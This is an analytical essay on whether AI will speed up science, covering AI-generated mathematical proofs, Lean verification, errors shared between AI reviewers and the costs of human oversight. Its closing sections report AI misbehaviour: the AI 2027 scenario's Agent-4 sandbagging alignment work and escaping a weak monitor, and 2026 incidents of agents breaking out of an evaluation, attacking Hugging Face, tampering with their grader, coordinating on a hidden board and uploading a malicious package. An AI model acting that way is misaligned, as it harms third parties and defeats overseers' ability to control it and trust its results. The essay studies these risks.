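Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he thought it more likely that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's unpublished research.

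Mestre's claim to have been first looks strong. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew of them. But Claude could have found them independently, which would still have been impressive. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for such an analysis.

Even then, people would deserve much of the credit. They chose a family of enzymes that had been productive before and gave the agents five examples to start from. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six people behind the work were senior molecular biologists. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing the exact prompts and a full record of the agents' actions, then letting outsiders repeat the search with less guidance.

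Mestre says he is ending his projects with Claude and moving to other models because of the dispute. Unpublished results are among the most useful things that human researchers have and AI lacks. If other scientists become afraid to share them, teams of people and AI will work less well even if Anthropic did nothing wrong.

### Whether AI can create new concepts

People might also remain necessary because AI improves existing ideas without replacing them. Asimov Press gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in mid-19th-century London. He found that deaths fell with height above the Thames and concluded that bad air was collecting in low places. An AI trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak better than he did, but it could not have discovered a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded anything about microbes.

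An AI model trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' orbits accurately without forming any representation of gravity. Google DeepMind's GNoME proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures, but most were known structure types with one element swapped for another.

The cholera example shows the limits of a fixed data set, which apply to people as well as AI. This is a weaker conclusion than the one Asimov Press draws. Farr himself could not find the microbe in his records. John Snow and Robert Koch made progress by collecting different evidence, Snow by comparing the water supplies of different households and Koch by using microscopes and cultures. Powerful AI could also request new measurements.

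The same essay suggests that an AI trained on breeding records would never discover the gene as a discrete unit of inheritance. But Gregor Mendel inferred discrete units decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. He planned his crosses of pea plants carefully, counted the offspring, and looked for a simple rule that explained the ratios. An AI that did the same might well discover the gene too. Some programs already search for simple rules. AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a set taken from physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71, although people already knew the equations and had picked out the relevant variables.

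The best counterexamples come from games. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that broke a rule every player learns early, and the move helped it win. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo Zero's developers, as saying that during 40 days of training the program rediscovered the corner openings people had refined over thousands of years, then discarded some of them for openings of its own. Professional players now study the new openings. In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat champions with unusually large bets that the best players did not use at the time.

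These cases show that AI can do more than recombine what people have already thought of, but not that it can replace a scientific framework. The rules of Go never change, and every game ends in a win or a loss, so AlphaGo Zero could test its ideas millions of times. A new theory can't be scored this way. At first, Hendrik Lorentz's theory of light and Albert Einstein's special relativity explained the known measurements about equally well. Einstein's proved better because it led to discoveries that nobody had foreseen, including the equivalence of mass and energy.

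An AI scientist would therefore have to judge which framework will be fruitful before the evidence is available. People are not reliably good at this either, and many physicists kept believing in the ether after Einstein had made it unnecessary. But people differ, and a few back unpopular ideas for years. In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, Qi (2026) argues that AI will need a similar diversity of ideas, and the ability to keep learning, before it can contribute much original science. Researchers have worked since the 1970s on programs that invent concepts their designers did not supply, and King regards the problem as unsolved.

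This weakness would have a limited effect on Amodei's forecast for biology. Most of the discoveries on his list, such as CRISPR and cheap genome sequencing, were new tools that fitted within existing biology. AI could probably develop many more such tools and treatments without overturning a theory. The weakness matters more in fundamental physics, and over periods longer than a decade, because there may eventually be fewer discoveries left to make within existing frameworks.

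### Why people could become more valuable, and then less

Economists have a more general argument that people will remain useful, which Amodei accepts for the near future in *Machines of Loving Grace*. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, the person doing the other 10 per cent becomes more productive and may earn more.

Suppose a study takes a scientist 40 hours and AI takes over 36 of them. She can now finish ten studies in the 40 hours that one used to take, so an hour of her work could be worth up to ten times as much. If AI then leaves her only 24 minutes of work per study, she can finish a hundred in that time. Her work becomes more valuable because she is the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. But if AI learns to do the last 24 minutes too, it can do the studies without her. So even if AI has made human researchers more valuable so far, its next improvement may not.

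The gain also depends on demand. If funders want only twice as many studies, a fifth of the scientists could complete them. Techno-Science predicts that demand will grow quickly, because each discovery opens further lines of research. If AI suggested hundreds of materials for storing energy, for example, chemists and engineers would have to study how stable each one was and how to manufacture it. The prediction is plausible as long as AI cannot do those follow-up studies. Once it can, further discoveries won't necessarily create more work for people.

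A person can do useful work even when AI is better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour one copy of an AI can analyse 100 data sets or inspect 10 samples, while a person can analyse 1 data set or inspect 5 samples. The AI gives up 10 analyses for every sample it inspects, but the person gives up only a fifth of one. A laboratory with a limited number of copies should therefore have the person inspect samples.

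Comparative advantage gives a human researcher a task but doesn't determine the wage. Suppose the AI can inspect ten samples an hour and the researcher can inspect five. If the AI costs $100 an hour, each sample it inspects costs $10, so the laboratory could pay the researcher up to $50 an hour. If the AI costs $1 an hour, the laboratory would pay the researcher at most 50 cents an hour.

Amodei expects the argument to fail in the long run because AI will become so cheap and broadly capable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he adds that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people at everything, even small drawbacks of dealing with them could outweigh what they contribute. In research, one such drawback is delay. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do 50 hours of human work while it waits an hour for an answer.

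He also doubts that people could keep moving to new kinds of work, as they did after earlier inventions. AI is taking on a very wide range of mental tasks at once, so it may learn the new work as quickly as people do. Human labour could stay valuable for years if the supply of computing power grows slowly or if robots improve slowly at physical work.

### Which contributions could last

King lists several things that human scientists still do better, including carrying out practical experiments, taking moral responsibility and identifying questions that matter rather than ones that are easy to answer. Some of these advantages depend on the weaknesses of present AI, while others depend on people's right to decide or on what people want.

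| Contribution | Why it comes from people now | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging when to persist and when to start again | Agents give up good ideas after weak tests | Agents that produce work experts would accept |
| Variety of ideas | AI models resemble one another more than people do | Training AI systems to differ usefully |
| Unpublished knowledge | Researchers have not written it down or shared it | Researchers recording it and trusting AI companies with it |
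| Delicate laboratory work | Robots handle unfamiliar tasks badly | Better robots |
| Choosing which benefits to pursue and which risks to accept | People will live with the results | A decision by people to hand over the choice |
| Consent to take part in a trial | Each person has a right to refuse | Nothing, while that right exists |

Practical know-how looks less secure as a human advantage than it once did. Much of what experienced scientists know, such as how to tell a faulty instrument from a surprising result, never appears in a paper, and students traditionally had to learn it by working beside someone. Qi argues that AI can learn such things if it takes part in everyday research, including the failures, and that developers can then copy that knowledge everywhere at once. Manual skill may be harder to replace than judgement. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots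 are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. People might therefore spend some years mainly carrying out experiments that AI has chosen, which is the arrangement Licklider disliked.

Choosing a research question requires both a prediction about which project will succeed and a decision about what is worth achieving, such as whether to work first on a common illness or on a rare one that kills children. AI may come to make the prediction better than any scientist. It could also estimate how many lives each project would save, but the estimate would not settle how much weight to give each group. That decision is part of what DeBardeleben calls institutional choice, and it would remain with people for as long as they wanted to keep it.

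Human authority can be worth keeping even though it rarely makes research faster. A patient may need a week to decide whether to join a trial, and a public debate about a risky experiment may take a year. Some people may also want to keep doing science because they enjoy understanding things, much as people still play chess although programs play it better. They would have good reasons to continue, but their work might no longer help find a cure.

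## Checking and absorbing results, with mathematics as the test case

A discovery adds little to progress until other researchers know it is correct and can use it. This should be easiest to do quickly in mathematics, because a computer can store the problem, search for an answer and check it, without slow physical experiments such as growing cells. DeBardeleben cites AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites a program and an automatic test scores each version. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

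AI companies also favour mathematics because it helps them train models, which they do by rewarding correct answers. The Economist notes that unsolved mathematical questions are especially valuable for this because a computer can verify the answers. Mathematics is therefore an easier test for the forecasts than medicine. If progress in mathematics stayed slow, a tenfold speed-up in medicine would look very unlikely, but fast progress in mathematics doesn't show that medicine will speed up too.

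### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write both a theorem and its proof. The theorem must use exact definitions, which rest on a few basic axioms. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before. An author who skips a step must mark the gap with the word "sorry", which anyone can search for. If the whole proof passes with no gaps and no added axioms, the theorem is true as written, unless the kernel has a bug. This holds no matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first.

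Writing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to Cook (2026) in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. One reason is that a paper can simply cite an earlier theorem, but for a Lean proof the theorem must also be proved in Lean. Epoch AI describes an 18-page paper that relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library, so the Lean version had to derive that result from first principles. AI now does much of this work.

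Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not be what the author meant. Suppose someone wants to show that every even number above 2 is divisible by 7, which is false, but mistakenly writes "every even prime number above 2". Lean would accept a proof, because no such primes exist and the statement therefore has no exceptions. Real mistakes, such as a missing condition in a definition hundreds of lines away, are usually harder to see.

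Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish whether the result is important or new. Novelty was the problem with Weil's retracted claim about the Erdős problems. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

A model asked to translate a wrong proof into Lean can even produce a correct one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a deliberately faulty proof. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have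 concluded that the faulty argument was sound.

### The Navier–Stokes result

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the best-known open problem about fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation. According to OpenAI's proof, the flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows.

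OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased model found the proof. Staff had some groups of agents try to prove that flows stay smooth and others try to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between them. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

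The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. At the $10 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5's output, they would have cost $1.3 million, slightly more than the prize.

The 88 hours also built on years of human work. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, said everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already solved a related problem. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the pair alleged OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denies this. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release,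 but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products improved its models.

Mathematicians told NPR in September that they believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Bastounis and colleagues then compared the paper with the Lean code and found the two did not match. In one place, the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives, which measure how sharply it changes, using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorems need m + 5, so they prove less. In another, the paper and the code give different bounds on a pressure term, using different arguments.

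These differences probably don't threaten the result. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper can't rely on Lean to confirm its arguments. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim covers all possible texts, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, and people can still compare one paper with its code.

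OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted that the Clay Institute had not accepted the result when OpenAI announced it. The institute's rules require publication and then a wait of at least two years, so formal acceptance would take far longer than the search did.

### The 722 manuscripts

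On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. If each family answers one of them, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent.

The method was much simpler than for Navier–Stokes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and that the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The few exceptions included a paper related to the Riemann hypothesis that people edited for readability. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI withheld the prompts, although the advisory group it had set up had asked companies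 to disclose them. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the collection, but nobody could have read the rest carefully in a day, so the share with errors may be higher.

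About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 216 results still have no Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

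The quality of the writing also varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Michael Douglas of Harvard said their release began a new era for mathematics. Both could be right, since a badly written proof can still settle an important question. OpenAI promises to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

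OpenAI released ten results in August. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In October, OpenAI warned that unverified results could contain errors and left much of the checking to other mathematicians.

### The degree–diameter table

The table of largest known graphs, with its 192 new records across 80 of 126 entries, avoids most of these difficulties. Each entry limits the number of links per point (the degree) and the number of steps between any two points (the diameter), and the aim is to include as many points as possible. With at most three links per point and two steps, one point can reach three others directly and six more in a second step, so no such graph can have more than 10 points, and mathematicians know one with exactly 10.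 For most larger combinations of degree and diameter, nobody knows the maximum.

A program can check a new record by counting each point's links and measuring its distance to every other point. No one has to translate an argument or follow how the search found the graph. A correctly checked graph remains valid even if a larger one replaces it as the record. People set the problem and maintain the table, while AI-assisted programs probably did much of the recent searching.

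Even so, the number of records overstates the progress. Each entry can have only one current record, so at least 112 of the 192 had already been superseded by 7 October. The records also don't prove that no larger graph exists, or explain why the best known graphs work.

### Claims since October

Later claims have widened the gap between having a proof and understanding it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound, which is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that the roughly million-line Lean code addressed the right problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page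 written proof, which OpenAI had still not released. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the result very important but doubted that it would change how physicists work.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he says he doesn't yet fully understand. The proof is mainly Lean code, which passes Lean's check but which he said "is full of garbage". James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct.

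Two Hindustan Times articles differ on how far outsiders have checked the proof. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. Three days later, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis. The articles may refer to different checks, because running the code is easier than inspecting every definition.

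Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

### When results arrive faster than people can read them

The effect of such releases on a field depends on how much reading each result needs. Suppose reviewers in some branch of mathematics can read 100 papers a year, and AI increases the number arriving each year from 100 to 1,000. The backlog then grows by 900 papers a year and reaches 9,000 after ten years. If reviewers read papers in order of arrival, a paper that arrives at that point waits 90 years.

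Now suppose half of the papers come with machine-checked proofs. If these need no reading, the backlog still grows by 400 a year. In practice, someone has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one and decide whether the result matters. The table also shows the backlog, measured in ordinary papers, if this work takes a fifth as long as reading an ordinary paper.

| | Reading needed per year | Backlog after ten years | Wait for a new paper |
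|---|---|---|---|
| No machine-checked proofs | 1,000 papers | 9,000 papers | 90 years |
| Half checked, needing no reading | 500 | 4,000 | 40 years |
| Half checked, needing a fifth of the reading | 600 | 5,000 | 50 years |
| All checked, needing a fifth of the reading | 200 | 1,000 | 10 years |

Checking half of the papers by machine can at most halve the reading, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law. To keep up with ten times as many papers, reviewers would have to cut the average time per paper to a tenth. The Yang–Mills committee may have come close to this by spending about two weeks checking the code against the problem, without trying to understand the whole proof.

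Reviewers could also ignore most of the papers. If only seven in 30 are relevant, as in Buzzard's sample, 1,000 papers contain about 233 worth reading. If someone could pick those out with little effort, the queue would still grow, but much more slowly. But Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that even going through the summaries of OpenAI's manuscripts was overwhelming, because the list ran to about 40 pages.

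How much the backlog matters depends on who does the next research. An AI could build on a theorem in a Lean library without anyone understanding it, so mathematics might advance quickly while human mathematicians fell behind. But mathematicians hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would give them ideas they could use elsewhere, not just confirm what almost all of them already believed. To get those ideas, someone has to extract them from the proof. AI might help with this too, and OpenAI has promised clearer papers and money for workshops.

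### More papers or more progress

Outside mathematics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a broader version of this argument in their 2025 essay "Could AI slow science?". They point out that the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, while progress has stayed level or slowed by the available measures. If progress is limited by how fast researchers can absorb results, using AI to write more papers is like adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam. They also worry that researchers will use AI tools they don't understand, and that better predictions could lead researchers to keep a flawed theory for longer.

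The trend Kapoor and Narayanan describe has another possible explanation. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded, scientists may have needed the extra papers just to keep progress from slowing. In that case, AI research labour would help a great deal. The two explanations predict different results from a sudden increase in papers, and mathematics is now seeing such an increase. If mathematicians are using many of the October results in their own work a few years from now, Kapoor and Narayanan's fear will look exaggerated for that field. Their case is stronger where checking is slow. It assumes only that AI speeds up writing more than checking, so it could hold even if AI is good at research.

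Checking has already fallen behind in programming, where Anthropic's engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Programmers can at least test code by running it, but there is no equivalent test for a claim about which diet prevents dementia.

### Chance findings when many agents search the same data

Having many AI researchers creates a further problem in fields that rely on statistics. Suppose 1,000 agents search the same set of medical records, each testing whether a different drug is associated with less dementia. Ten of the drugs really are. Each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real association and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

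The agents find eight of the ten real associations. They also report about 50 false ones, 5 per cent of the other 990. Only about one finding in seven is real, even though no agent made a mistake. If 100,000 agents tested less and less likely ideas and the data still contained only ten real associations, they would report eight true findings and about 5,000 false ones.

Statisticians can correct for this by dividing the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely. But with the same records, the chance of detecting a real association falls from 80 to about 10 per cent, so the agents would find only about one of the ten real associations. Restoring the 80 per cent chance takes about three times as many patients.

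Researchers could instead test the 58 findings again on new patients. About six real associations and two or three false ones would pass, which is a great improvement. But AI can't produce new patients by thinking, and Tomašev and colleagues expect them to become harder to recruit if AI develops treatments for ever smaller groups. They also point out that old records show correlations, not causes. A drug might be associated with less dementia only because doctors prescribe it to healthier people, and repeating the test on similar records would never reveal that error.

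Corrections for multiple testing work only if everyone knows how many tests the agents ran. Eight striking results look convincing if nobody mentions the other 992 tests. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Those failures don't affect whether a proof is valid, but in medicine, unreported failures would make the reported successes weaker evidence. This problem could be easier to fix with AI agents than it has been with people, since software can log every test automatically.

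### AI reviewers that share the author's mistakes

AI could shorten all these queues by reviewing papers as fast as it writes them, and it has already done some useful reviewing. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare one lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes. Astra had also done the original Lean work, so a model can catch a mistake that another copy of it made. But the researchers had told it which lemma worried them. Without such guidance, the AI reviewer in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues buried the most serious faults among minor ones.

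Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose 100 papers each contain one error and each AI reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, one reviewer will miss about ten errors, two together will miss about one, and three will probably miss none.

Now suppose that 20 of the papers rest on a false belief that the author and every reviewer learned from the same training data, so no reviewer objects to them. With one reviewer, 28 faulty papers pass. With two, about 21 pass, and with a million, 20 still do. The reviewers' agreement would also make those 20 papers look unusually reliable. DeBardeleben warns that agreement among models can't establish that an idea is sound if the models share training data and fail in the same ways. This example assumes the reviewers are honest. An AI that deceives its reviewers is a problem of control.

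AI reviewers trained by different companies on different data should share fewer errors, and human reviewers should share fewer still, though they are slow and have learned from many of the same textbooks. The best protection is evidence that doesn't depend on any reviewer's beliefs, such as a proof checker's verdict or a new measurement. Developers could also estimate how many errors AI reviewers share with AI authors by collecting AI-written papers that later experiments contradicted and counting how many the reviewers had approved before the experiments.

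## Whether people can stay in control of the work

An AI reviewer that hid faults on purpose would do more damage than one that reported honestly but shared an author's false belief. The hopeful forecasts mostly set that possibility aside. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* the dream of a civilisation that has already dealt with the risks. Altman likewise puts solving alignment before the benefits he predicts. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade therefore assumes that people stay in control, and makes no allowance for the chance that they don't.

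### Alignment, oversight and accountability

Staying in control has three separate requirements. Alignment means AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Oversight means people can understand what the systems are doing and stop them. Accountability means whoever directs the systems must answer to others, such as courts, voters or regulators.

Any of these can fail while the other two hold. A badly aligned system may do little harm if its overseers notice the problem and switch it off. A perfectly aligned system could help a dictator, because it would do exactly what its user intended. Amodei therefore lists the seizure of power by a government or company separately from the risk that AI develops aims of its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise distinguish a takeover by AI from a takeover by the people who control it.

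Amodei thinks AI could become dangerous even though developers train it to do as people ask. AI systems have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests, and he says training one is more like growing something than building it. But he also rejects the argument that, because power helps with almost any goal, training an AI on many different goals must give it a drive for power. He thinks this mistakes a loose argument about incentives for a proof. It also assumes that an AI pursues a single narrow aim, whereas his company's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

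Amodei's own worry, which needs fewer assumptions, is that AI systems behave unpredictably and that some of their odd behaviour will be both persistent and destructive. A model might, for example, treat its situation as a video game in which it has to defeat all the other players. Tests might never reveal this behaviour. The review *On the Adolescence of Technology* objects that Amodei caricatures people who are more worried than he is, and that he rules out nearly every remedy that involves enough sacrifice to help. The objection about remedies was stronger in January 2026 than in September, when he called for a slowdown.

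### What a day of approval costs

Oversight takes up a larger share of the total time as the rest of the work gets faster. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with nine days of work and one day for a person to examine and approve the plan. If AI makes the nine days of work 100 times faster, the cycle takes 1.09 days, a 9.2-fold speed-up, as Amdahl's law predicts. Without the approval, it would take 0.09 days, a 111-fold speed-up.

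| When a person must approve | Average length of a cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Every cycle, without AI | 10 days | 1 |
| Every cycle, with AI | 1.09 days | 9.2 |
| One cycle in 20, with AI | 0.14 days | 71 |
| Never, with AI | 0.09 days | 111 |

Before AI, dropping approval would have saved a laboratory a tenth of its time, but now it would save 92 per cent of the time a cycle still takes. Approval is as useful as ever, but a laboratory that dropped it would finish about 12 cycles for every one finished by a rival that kept it. Keeping approval would also require more approvers. With 1,000 projects running at once, a laboratory would need about 920, compared with about 100 before AI.

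The usual reply is that people need to approve only high-stakes steps. They would have to approve releasing a modified organism, which can cause harm and is hard to undo, but not rerunning an analysis. If one cycle in 20 needs approval, most of the speed-up remains.

But someone has to decide which cycles need human approval. If a person working an eight-hour day spent half an hour sorting each cycle, the speed-up would fall from 71-fold to about 49-fold. If AI did the sorting, it would take almost no time, but a misaligned system could label a dangerous step as routine. A laboratory could avoid some of this difficulty with a fixed list, requiring approval for any work with a dangerous pathogen, any large purchase and any change to the AI's own training, however the AI rated the risk. The list would still miss dangers that nobody had foreseen, including steps that look harmless but are dangerous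 in combination.

### A century of history in ten years

Even with aligned AI and good oversight, people would have many more decisions to make each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. In their version, pilots make the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925, and astronauts reach the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

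Faster laboratories don't make people think faster. If human thought sped up along with everything else, the same history would simply take less time. To show what happens when it doesn't, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a second version, in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations and believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

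The argument is stronger for slow institutions than for the missile crisis. Faster research would not by itself shorten a crisis, because ships would still need days to cross the Atlantic, and two governments that wanted 13 days could usually take them. But if a legislature takes three years to study a technology and pass a law, the technology has advanced three years by the time the law passes. If research moved ten times as fast, the technology would have advanced by 30 years of progress at today's pace.

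AI advisers could help with such decisions, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that governments should settle some questions beforehand. For instance, they want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across several democratic countries, which would make it harder for any one group to monopolise powerful AI.

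### How control is lost in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how people might lose control without anyone making an obviously foolish decision. A fictional company uses each generation of its AI to build the next. These systems take over more and more of the research, until the staff can barely follow it. One generation, Agent-4, reasons in a form that people can't read. Its training has made it good at research without making it share its developers' goals, and the company relies on an older, weaker AI to watch it.

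In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI system called Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on alignment and plans to design a successor that will serve its own aims. Researchers find signs of this but no proof. A Chinese competitor is only months behind, and a small committee of company leaders and officials must decide what to do. In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Its successor wins the trust of governments, gains influence over much of the economy, and eventually kills nearly everyone.

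In the other ending, the committee slows down, shuts off Agent-4 and has researchers build successors whose reasoning people can read. Alignment and oversight succeed and humanity survives, but a very small group now directs the most powerful technology in history, and accountability remains weak.

The story's bad ending depends on several conditions holding at once, though each is possible. One is an extremely strong self-improvement loop. Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic progress about 50-fold, so a two-month investigation would mean giving up more than eight years of progress at the old pace. With a fivefold speed-up, the company would give up ten months, and the committee could stop much more easily. The bad ending also requires unwanted aims that survive training, a competitor close enough to make a pause frightening, and people willing to give an AI they don't understand wide access to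 the world.

### Limiting what systems may do

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that last condition in "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning what it can change in the world. However capable a system is, organisations can decide which files, machines and money it may use. Engineers already give each program only the access it needs, monitor it for unusual behaviour and install automatic shut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such control to take up a growing part of people's jobs.

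They also expect companies to want it, because an unreliable AI makes a poor product. The history of self-driving cars offers some support for this. Uber and General Motors gave up their robotaxi projects in the years after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding. The incentive is weaker for an AI company's internal research, where customers never see the accidents.

Under this approach, an AI that designs proteins could use a database and send designs to a laboratory without having a bank account or access to its own training. Amodei, however, expects powerful AI to order materials and direct experiments itself. A laboratory that withheld these abilities would be safer but would work more slowly. The disagreement with *AI 2027* is over whether such limits would hold against a system much more capable than the people who designed them.

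### Unauthorised actions and training pauses in 2026

A partial test of human control came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm that acted as "a fanatically devoted collective". Agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to break into the program that graded them. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, agents in training had shared an unofficial message board for months, and OpenAI discovered it only after the attack.

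The incident shows that both alignment and oversight can fail at a leading company, but not that the agents had a lasting wish for power. METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, which is closer to cheating in an exam. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could say that OpenAI built its barriers badly and should build better ones. Someone convinced by *AI 2027* could answer that the agents found weaknesses before the people responsible for them did.

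Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this.

Amodei's own company, Anthropic, has had similar trouble. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public library of Python software. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei attributes Anthropic's incidents partly to faulty training environments that staff had failed to filter out. This explanation is fairly encouraging, since a company can repair its training, but he also admits that people understand only a tiny fraction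 of what happens inside the models.

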